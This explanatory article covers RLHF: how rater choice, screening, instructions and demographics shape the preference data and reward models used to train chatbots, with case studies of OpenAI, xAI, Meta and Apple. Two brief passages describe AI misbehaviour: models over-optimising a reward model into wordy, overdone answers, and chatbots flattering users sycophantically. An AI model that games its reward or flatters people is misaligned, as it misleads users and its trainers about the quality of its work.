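# How the choice of raters and their instructions shapes the human feedback used to train AI

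## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and then to imitate example answers. Neither stage provides much information about which of two passable answers people would prefer. To get that information, developers pay people, known as raters (or annotators or labelers in many papers), to compare or score the model's answers. Developers then adjust the model so that it more often produces the kind of answer the raters favoured.

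In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the practical reason for training AI on people's comparisons of answers. Politeness, safety and tone are hard to define as one correct answer, and most people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

However, the result depends on who does the comparing and what they have been told. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained before ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, its developers, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), acknowledged that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to "human values" more broadly.

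### One prompt, two answers

PRISM is a dataset of feedback that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave on 21 language models. In one prompt, a rater asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. An older model gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

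Liu and colleagues use this pair as their running example. It is an easy one because one of the answers is wrong, but the choice alone is not enough to tell why the rater made it. A rater who didn't know who governs South Africa and simply liked the longer, more careful reply would have recorded the same choice.

These two answers came from different models. A developer training a model would normally take both answers from that model or a closely related one, because models have different habits, which makes comparisons of another model's answers less useful. Before judging, the rater reads the instructions, meaning everything raters are told about how to judge, including guidelines, definitions, examples and the wording of the question on the screen. The rater then responds in the format the developers have set, which may be a score for each answer, say from 1 to 5, or a choice between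 answers.

According to *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook on RLHF, the most common rating format is a Likert scale (an ordered answer scale) that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain A or B before training, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking provides a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36.

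Each stored record contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. A collection of these records is called preference data. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, since the rater has only marked one as better than the other.

### From choices to a reward

A reward model is a second model, which developers train on preference data to predict how good people would find an answer. They usually start from a language model and replace its final layer, the part that outputs next-word probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. To fit that number to the raters' choices they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

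P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. The rewards r_A and r_B are the numbers that the reward model assigns to the two answers. The notation exp means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. If the rewards are equal, P is one half. The further r_A rises above r_B, the closer P comes to 1.

Suppose raters prefer A 65% of the time. The odds are 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.86 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.86 is about 0.62, which is the reward gap. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. The raters' choices determine only the gap, so rewards of 0.62 and 0 fit them exactly as well as rewards of 100.62 and 100. A single reward therefore has no meaning on its own, and developers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scale so that the answers their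 raters had written averaged zero.

Training fits the reward model by minimizing the total penalty over all recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With a reward gap of 0.62, each vote for A adds 0.43 to the total and each vote for B adds 1.05. If 100 votes split 65 to 35, no other gap gives a lower total. Developers rarely have 100 votes on one pair, however. Most InstructGPT comparisons came from a single rater, to save money, so nobody observed a 65% preference for those pairs. The reward model has to estimate such percentages from choices between other, similar answers, so a rater's habits can also affect the reward of answers the rater never saw.

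In the last step, the language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no part in this step, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and is least reliable on answers unlike those they saw. If the penalty is too small, training can settle on repetitive, wordy or overdone answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers can then collect comparisons on the improved model, refit the reward model and train again.

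*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each reward with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. The raters' choices enter both methods through the same formula, so a fault in the preference data affects DPO too.

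### Where people's choices enter

Developers decide who rates and what "better" means. For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose about 40 contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial task, so the researchers' judgement shaped the rater pool before OpenAI collected any comparisons for training.

Instructions set which good qualities raters should prioritize when those qualities conflict. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluation they asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks for something dangerous, the same rater could well prefer a full answer under the first instructions and a refusal under the second.

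The answer format limits what a rater can report. An eight-point scale, for example, leaves no way to report a tie. Disagreement between raters is directly visible only when developers collect more than one rating per pair. They then need a rule, such as an average or a majority vote, to turn those ratings into training data. Even without such a rule, fitting one reward model to many people's choices merges them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference. The resulting score depends on how developers sampled the comparisons and on the formula and penalty they fitted. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* that neither the preference data nor the Bradley-Terry formula explicitly accounts for fairness between groups of people.

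Developers also choose how many rounds of rating to run. In each round, raters score a batch of outputs, and the model may or may not be retrained before the next one. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weekly deliveries, with the first ones used largely for calibration. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Meta collected ratings for Llama 2, a 2023 model, in 14 stages.

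### Random error, shared bias and disagreement over values

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same answer. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a common statistic, corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If raters choose between two options that come up equally often, 73% agreement is an alpha of about 0.46.

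Low agreement between raters can have different causes. The 65% preference from earlier could arise because every rater leans towards A but picks B 35% of the time, or because 65 raters in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 35 firmly prefer B. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of 0.62, and two raters drawn at random would agree about 55% of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because firm raters would repeat their answers, while wavering raters would match their earlier choice only about 55% of the time.

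Wavering, slips and fatigue cause random error. They push different ratings in different directions, so averaging removes most of their effect. Suppose scores on a seven-point scale scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of 1. If 25 raters score without influencing one another, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.2. Collecting more ratings reduces the error, as does giving careless raters less weight. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model differences in reliability, which multiplies the reward gap by a reliability number for each rater. At a gap of 0.62, a rater with reliability 2 picks A about 78% of the time, and a rater with reliability 0 picks A half the time.

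Shared bias is an error in the same direction across a rater pool. If all 25 raters score confident-sounding answers half a point too high, their average is also half a point too high, and averaging 2,500 raters with the same tendency would not reduce the error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. High inter-rater agreement doesn't rule out shared bias, because raters may agree by making the same mistake.

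Instructions can also produce shared bias. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, including what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility (admitting the limits of one's knowledge), but they reported no experiment to test it. More ratings under the same instructions would not have helped. Correcting shared bias requires different instructions, different raters, or a check against something independent of the raters, such as established facts.

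Careful raters who understand a question in the same way may still disagree because they hold different values. Averaging their ratings corrects no error and may produce a compromise that nobody wanted. Scoring each rater's reliability doesn't help either, because the score could only represent someone who firmly prefers B as reliably mistaken about A. Expertise does not necessarily resolve the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of expert ratings in mental health, describes the disagreement it found as normative and rooted in the experts' differing frameworks. Someone has to decide whose judgement should count, and for what. Ouyang and colleagues suggested, for instance, that raters from a minority group might get more weight on text that disproportionately affects that group.

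Telling these cases apart in real data is hard. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have put great effort into combining ratings and too little into checking whether the ratings express preferences at all. They say aggregation recovers the signal when raters share an understanding of the question, hold stable views on it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. In experiments on two datasets, including PRISM, they removed the raters whose own answers were least consistent. This flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The results depended on which raters were kept, but it is less clear whether those raters were nearer the truth, since removing people may also change the mix of opinions.

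Consistency checks also miss cases where raters interpret the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can apply that reading consistently. Clearer instructions might resolve their disagreement, even though it looks like one over values.

### Human ratings beside other signals in 2026

Machines now provide some of the feedback that human raters used to give. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, often guided by written principles. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) discusses human feedback and verifiable rewards alongside a newer approach that uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria. An AI judge assesses each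 criterion separately, and developers combine the results into a reward. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and preferences are the two dominant forms of feedback where no automatic check exists.

Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because a check for correctness does not cover helpfulness, safety or tone. AI feedback can assess these qualities at much lower cost, but it replaces people's preferences with an AI judge's, and any bias in the judge passes into training. Many developers therefore keep some human supervision. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert notes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how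 much from AI.

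## Who companies hire to rate and what they tell them

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues published one of the more detailed public accounts of a commercial rater pool. They described how they chose and instructed InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors, and gave some details of who the contractors were. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Rater pools have since grown far larger, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from leaked documents and workers' accounts.

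### InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI put candidates through four checks. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own. They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared those rankings with their own too. They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Lastly, they named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on the first two checks and 6 out of 7 on the writing, then made the final choice subjectively.

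The last question was partly a substitute for demographic criteria, which OpenAI could not use when hiring contractors, for legal reasons. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content about many groups. But the question measured people's confidence, and they can be confident about groups they know little about.

Nineteen raters, about half the team, answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Around three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Just over half identified as Southeast Asian, about a third as white and a tenth as Black. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American and 5% Zimbabwean. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Because so few people answered, 22% represents only four raters and 5% only one.

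The instructions were long and changed during the project. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but to favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice or loan applications. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Early on, the researchers had also asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class.

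Raters could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so OpenAI's staff shaped the ratings through their answers as well as through hiring and the written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the model.

### How screening can remove dissent

A low score for agreement with researchers doesn't show whether a candidate is careless or is careful and sees things differently.

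Suppose 70 of 100 candidates share the researchers' outlook and 30 do not. They take a trial of 100 two-option items, and the two outlooks favour opposite answers on 20 of them. All the candidates are equally careful and pick the answer their own outlook favours 85% of the time. Those who share the researchers' outlook match the researchers' answers on about 85 items. The others match on about 68 of the 80 items where the outlooks agree but only 3 of the 20 where they differ, or about 71 in total. If candidates must match at least 75 answers to pass, nearly everyone in the larger group passes, but only about one in six in the smaller group does. The smaller group makes up 30% of the candidates but only about 7% of those who pass.

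The share of ratings on the contested items that favour the researchers' answer then rises from 64% to about 80%. The reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula grows from about 0.6 to 1.4. Two raters drawn at random would agree about 68% of the time instead of 54%. This higher agreement looks like an improvement in quality, although no rater has become more careful.

OpenAI's published figures show no sign that screening made its raters much more uniform, but the effect could easily exist without showing up in them. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. These held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. If screening had made the pool much more uniform, one would expect the screened raters to agree more often. The held-out raters also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about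 as often as the screened raters did.

In another check, the researchers split the screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. Individual raters' quirks therefore mattered little, but because all five groups had passed the same screening, the check didn't show how well the models would predict other people's choices.

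Averages like these are a poor measure of agreement on contested items because there were so few of them. Raters marked 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model as sensitive, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. If 5% of items were contested and screening raised agreement on them from 54% to 68%, overall agreement would rise by only 0.7 points, less than the margin of error on OpenAI's figures. A company that wants careful raters with varied outlooks could screen with questions that have checkable answers, or test whether candidates judge the same item the same way twice.

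### OpenAI's raters in 2026

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the technology news site 404 Media, used leaked internal documents to describe a current OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies. The summary matters because a rater who misreads the request may penalize the reply that answered it best.

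The contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's past requests and where the user may live. InstructGPT's raters usually saw a prompt without knowing where it came from. The extra context may help raters judge whether a reply suits the person who asked, but it exposes private information. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal details, and acknowledged that some can get through.

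In one guide, OpenAI tells the contractors that an excellent response should be accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". They also train ChatGPT not to present itself as a person and to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them regardless of merit. These instructions are prescriptive, because OpenAI sets a standard and asks raters to apply it. With descriptive instructions, a company asks raters for their own view, and raters who simply reported which reply they liked more might well reward flattery. The ratings from Project Lily therefore partly record OpenAI's view of how a chatbot should behave, as applied by contractors, so they don't simply measure what people like.

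Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the work of others. Contractors may not use AI in their work, and reviewers may not use translation tools or the writing aid Grammarly either. Reviewers are also barred from using AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell a suspected contractor what raised the suspicion.

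Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about this work said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted to using it and shared a termination letter. Another gave only an impression, saying that "tons" had been caught among thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

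When raters let a chatbot choose for them, some of the ratings come from a machine, and the developer may not know which ones. This can do more damage than careless rating. Suppose people prefer answer A 65% of the time, and a tenth of raters start choosing at random. The recorded preference for A weakens slightly, to 63.5%, but its direction doesn't change. Now suppose people are evenly split between a longer and a shorter answer, and a tenth of raters consult the same chatbot, which always picks the longer one. The longer answer now wins 55% of the time. The raters who used the chatbot share its bias, so their ratings are not independent even though they never spoke to one another.

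Some people also rate badly on purpose. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst ones to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating the same kind of material. That is plausible for random choices, but when only one person rates each pair, as with most of InstructGPT's comparisons, there is no second rating to expose a sabotaged one.

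### The workforce in the United States

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, gives some idea of who does this work in the US. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, produced it with the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The sample includes content moderators and people who rate search results, as well as chatbot raters.

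Of those who gave their gender, 52% were women and 39% were men. Of those who gave their race or ethnicity, 80% were white, 10% Hispanic or Latino, 9% Asian or Pacific Islander and 8% Black. A third of respondents reported a disability, and some said they valued the work because they could do it from home. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median time with the current employer was one year. These respondents differ greatly from the InstructGPT respondents, most of whom lived outside the US or held other nationalities. The contrast suggests that human feedback may come from very different people depending on the vendor and the country, but neither survey used a random sample, so comparing them can't show how the workforce has changed.

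The respondents worked for 28 vendors, the largest being Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. About seven in ten had to meet average time targets, and more than half of those felt the targets often left too little time to do a task accurately. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. Tone and layout are easier to judge in that time than facts are to check, so time pressure could push many raters towards the same shortcuts. However, AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked workers about their conditions and did not test their ratings.

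Many workers complained about their training and instructions. Of the respondents, 36% called their training ineffective and only 15% called it highly effective. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. By contrast, all 19 InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do. OpenAI's team of 40 had direct access to researchers, which probably made them easier to instruct than thousands of people working through subcontractors. They may also have been reluctant to criticize the company that hired them.

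A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover the range of AI answers they saw. On a subjective task, accuracy can only mean agreement with the employer's chosen answer. The target therefore continues to screen raters after they are hired, because those who regularly disagree can lose work just as careless ones can. Only 14% of respondents found the measures for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31% had been suspended.

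AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google changed its guidance for raters who lacked the "critical expertise" to judge a specialized answer from its Gemini chatbot. Google had previously encouraged them to skip such answers. It now encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A layperson can usefully judge whether a medical answer is clear, but a single score does not show which parts the rater could not assess. The two groups warn that the change risks making Gemini less accurate, though their report does not measure this effect or include a reply from Google.

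### Guidelines on contested subjects

In February 2023, after complaints about political bias in ChatGPT, OpenAI published part of the guidelines for its raters, whom it called reviewers. In the accompanying post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, OpenAI said that reviewers should not favour any political group and that any biases that emerged anyway "are bugs, not features". It held weekly meetings with reviewers to answer questions and clarify the guidance.

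*'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023), published in *Fortune*, described OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers. On "culture war" subjects such as abortion and transgender rights, OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to describe viewpoints without judging one group as good or bad. The chatbot could offer an argument for using more fossil fuels. It was not to argue in its own voice for genocide or terrorist attacks, though it could describe the arguments that historical people and movements had made. Most people would probably accept both rules, but together they show that neutrality requires first deciding which questions are open to debate, a decision that OpenAI made and the reviewers applied.

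In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, based on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees, described a training document for the "tutors" who rate Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI told tutors to be unbiased, not to moralize, and to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion, but it was also not supposed to claim that both sides had merit "when, in fact, they do not".

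xAI gave tutors worked examples of how to apply these principles. Grok should answer "a hard yes" when asked whether white people can be affected by racism, and xAI marked a reply about racism's impact on marginalized groups as a violation. It also marked down a reply about "Disney's diversity quota" that called the policy potentially beneficial for representation. Examples like these may guide raters more than a general principle does, because raters can compare a new answer with them directly. Both companies could tell raters to "be unbiased" and still get opposite scores for the same answer.

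Four workers told Business Insider that xAI's training seemed to heavily prioritize right-wing beliefs. One thought the process for training tutors was designed to filter out people with more left-leaning views. Another, who had worked in the industry before, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to requests for comment. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of its 1,500 data annotators while still recruiting specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Cuts on that scale could substantially change the makeup of a rater pool.

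In 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz obtained a document of more than 200 pages in which Meta told its staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. The rules set a minimum standard, and Meta noted that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The document permitted romantic role-play with children and statements that demean people for protected characteristics, including, as PC Gamer reported, a claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them. It did not comment on the rule about demeaning statements.

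How a rater judges such an output can depend on the form of the question. Under Meta's rule, a rater choosing between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would have to mark it acceptable, but the same rater could rank it below every alternative if asked which answer was best.

Politico obtained two versions of the guidelines for annotators at Transperfect, an Apple subcontractor with a team of about 200 in Barcelona, the newer dating from March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to the US presidency. According to MobileSyrup's (2025) summary of the findings, Apple now wanted more care with diversity programmes, elections and vaccines. Particle News, an aggregator, adds that the revision dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and had annotators treat prompts about Apple's own reputation as sensitive. Apple and Transperfect both denied any change of policy, AppleInsider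 reported, and Transperfect pointed to more than 70 routine updates in a year. The frequency of updates doesn't settle whether this one was political, but it does mean that ratings collected a few months apart may follow different rules, even when they come from the same annotators.

### From a guideline to a model's behaviour

These documents are evidence of what companies wanted. A guideline changes a model only if raters understand and follow it, their ratings differ from what they would have given anyway, and those ratings carry enough weight against other influences on the model. Later sections cover experiments on the first two steps and on trained models. The reporting on xAI, Meta and Apple is mostly about the documents.

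Grok did not turn out as xAI's instructions to its tutors intended. *Grok Grok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how the chatbot "turned out rather woke" and strongly critical of both Trump and Musk. The text Grok first learned from, or data from other sources, may have outweighed the tutors' ratings. Perhaps the tutors applied the guidelines less strictly than xAI hoped, or Grok would have leaned even further that way without them. Finding out would require comparing Grok with a version trained on different ratings.

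Raters are not to blame for everything a chatbot does. When Grok posted offensive material in July 2025, xAI traced the behaviour to specific lines in Grok's system prompt (explanation reproduced in Willison, 2025). A system prompt is the text a developer gives a model before each conversation. One of the lines described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, without collecting new ratings.

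OpenAI's documents show the same gap. OpenAI intended the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how its models should behave, partly as guidelines for the people who produce RLHF data. It based some of the text on earlier internal documentation but had not yet used the draft. It was also developing ways for models to learn directly from the document, which would leave raters out. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

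*SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test whether 16 models from six developers followed their own developer's published guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, did best with an average of 84%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation and higher ones on presenting varied political opinions. The scores don't show whether a model followed a guideline because raters enforced it or would have behaved that way regardless.

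### What companies disclose about their raters

Companies have published principles for their models more readily than facts about the people who apply them. In its 2023 post, OpenAI wrote that it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers, without violating privacy rules and norms, because this was "an additional source of potential bias in system outputs". A table by nationality and age could identify individuals in a team of 40, but that risk is much smaller in a pool of ten thousand.

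Subcontracting makes information about raters harder to gather. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, employs some workers directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, so Google may be several contracts removed from the person giving a score. Many workers have signed non-disclosure agreements. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found too little public data even to determine the size of the global workforce. The legal bar OpenAI cited in 2022 applied to hiring by demographics and did not prevent a voluntary, anonymous survey afterwards.

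Open research projects can give more detail. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes a multilingual model trained partly on material from 2,997 participants in 110 countries, including 204,000 prompts and answers by native speakers of 65 languages. An outsider can see from this which languages are well covered. The paper also explains how another of the project's datasets was cleaned. At least two reviewers inspected each template for generating prompts, and a third broke ties. However, counts of countries and languages do not reveal the participants' age, religion or politics. Without records of these, a project cannot test whether its contributors' backgrounds affected the data.

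## How ratings differ between demographic groups

Researchers need data on both raters' backgrounds and their ratings to test whether one affects the other, and few projects record both. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets of safety ratings that included the raters' demographics and some indication of where they came from, such as country of birth or residence.

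Two of the eight datasets, PRISM and DICES, contain ratings of chatbot conversations. In DICES, 119 people in the US and India judged whether 990 conversations were safe, with about 52 people rating each conversation. D3 has the most raters, with 4,309 people in more than ten countries scoring online comments for offensiveness. The other five datasets cover hate speech, toxic posts, harmful topics and AI-generated images.

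### Countries and cultures

Saakyan and colleagues examined whether culture explains differences between raters that age, gender and ethnicity do not. They assigned raters to cultural zones on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges countries by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. Countries in the same zone share values and history but are not always in the same region, so the Latin America zone includes the Philippines.

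They then modelled each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + group effects + rater's baseline + item's baseline + remainder

A rater's baseline is how high or low that person tends to score all items, and an item's baseline is how high or low raters in general score it. If some groups tend to rate more strictly than others, adding group effects to the model reduces the unexplained variance in raters' baselines. The table shows this reduction for each dataset, with brackets marking additions that did not significantly improve the model's fit.

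| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Demographics alone | Cultural zone alone | Zone added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | about 1,300 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| D3 | Online comments | 4,309 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| CREHate | Toxic posts | about 1,000 | 5.6% | (0.4%) | 1.1% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | about 1,400 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
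| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | (10.5%) | (1.7%) | (2.1%) |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% | (none) |
| CulturalFrames | AI-generated images | 379 | (4.4%) | 18.4% | 18.5% |

In six of the eight datasets, adding cultural zones significantly improved a model that already included demographics. This is good evidence that people from different cultures rate differently, and that age and gender don't fully explain the difference. But the effects are small. Adding zones reduced the unexplained variance by 4.6% on average, or by 2.7% without CulturalFrames. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so differences between the raters are hard to separate from differences between the images. Most of the variation in strictness is between people of the same cultural zone, age group and gender.

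Neither demographics nor cultural zone consistently explained more of the variance. Each alone explained about 5% on average, but cultural zone explained far more than demographics in D3 and far less in CREHate. D3 did not record ethnicity, which may be why its demographics explained so little. In DICES, the effect of cultural zone is the difference between American and Indian raters. PRISM's participants rated their own conversations, so part of any difference between countries could come from what people in each country chose to talk about.

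Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items a less varied rater pool would misjudge. They divided the map into four quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. For example, one D3 comment asked how many more decades the Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. In most of the datasets, 11% to 14% of all items were culturally sensitive.

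The estimate depends heavily on a lenient threshold. A quadrant needed only three raters, and two "unsafe" votes out of three were enough to count an item as sensitive if the other quadrants clearly considered it safe. If 30% of people in every quadrant considered an item unsafe, three raters from one quadrant would still produce two or more "unsafe" votes about 22% of the time by chance. Under a stricter threshold, which three raters can meet only if they all agree, the share of sensitive items falls to about 3%. Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate.

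Some items may also be sensitive because one group is stricter in general, not because the groups view particular content differently. A stricter group will often be the only one to object to a borderline item. In DICES, Indian raters alone considered 107 of the 130 sensitive conversations unsafe, which fits this explanation. American raters alone objected to the other 23, which general strictness doesn't explain, although chance might account for some of them.

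Strict raters lower every score they give, but when raters choose between two answers, general strictness cancels out because it lowers both equally. A group changes which answer is preferred only if it judges particular content differently. Most of the group effects in the table are differences in general strictness, so they apply more directly to scores than to the comparisons that developers usually collect for training.

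### Race, age and education in the United States

POPQUORN is an earlier, widely cited dataset of ratings by Americans, introduced in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023). Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 people through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, and matched them to the US population by sex, age and race. In one of four tasks, 262 of these people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, with each person rating about 50 comments.

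After allowing for differences between the comments, Black raters gave scores about 0.29 points higher than white raters did. People aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did. Women's and men's scores differed by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. Education had no significant effect either. Compared with raters who had finished only high school, those with a college degree gave scores 0.02 points lower and those with a graduate degree gave scores 0.05 points higher.

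Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran this analysis with a separate baseline for each rater, and none of the demographic differences remained significant. Pei and Jurgens's model had allowed for differences between comments but not between individual raters, so it counted 50 scores from one stern person as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group.

Adding individual baselines hardly changed the estimates. The gap between Black and Asian raters, for example, was 0.18 points without them and 0.19 with them. However, its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16, because the sample now counted as 262 people rather than 13,036 independent ratings. The age differences came closest to remaining significant. Raters between 25 and 39 gave scores 0.26 to 0.30 points lower than the oldest group did, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.08. POPQUORN had too few raters to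 distinguish differences of this size from chance variation in who took part, so it doesn't show that racial or age differences in offensiveness ratings are absent.

The same caution applies to the finding on education. In the new analysis, the difference between raters with graduate degrees and those with college degrees could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to +0.25 points, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

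Saakyan and colleagues' study of eight datasets gives firmer support for POPQUORN's general claim that demographic groups rate differently. They included a baseline for each rater from the start and still found significant demographic effects in six of the datasets. But they tested age, gender and ethnicity together, so their result does not confirm any particular gap reported in POPQUORN.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average scores with earlier scores from other people for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for white raters but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, which they took as a sign that the earlier scores came mostly from white people. The gap may be partly due to group size. Each comment received about nine ratings, and in a sample that mirrors the US population only about one would come from a Black rater. An average based on one person is much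 noisier than one based on six, so it would correlate less well with the earlier scores even if both groups held the same views.

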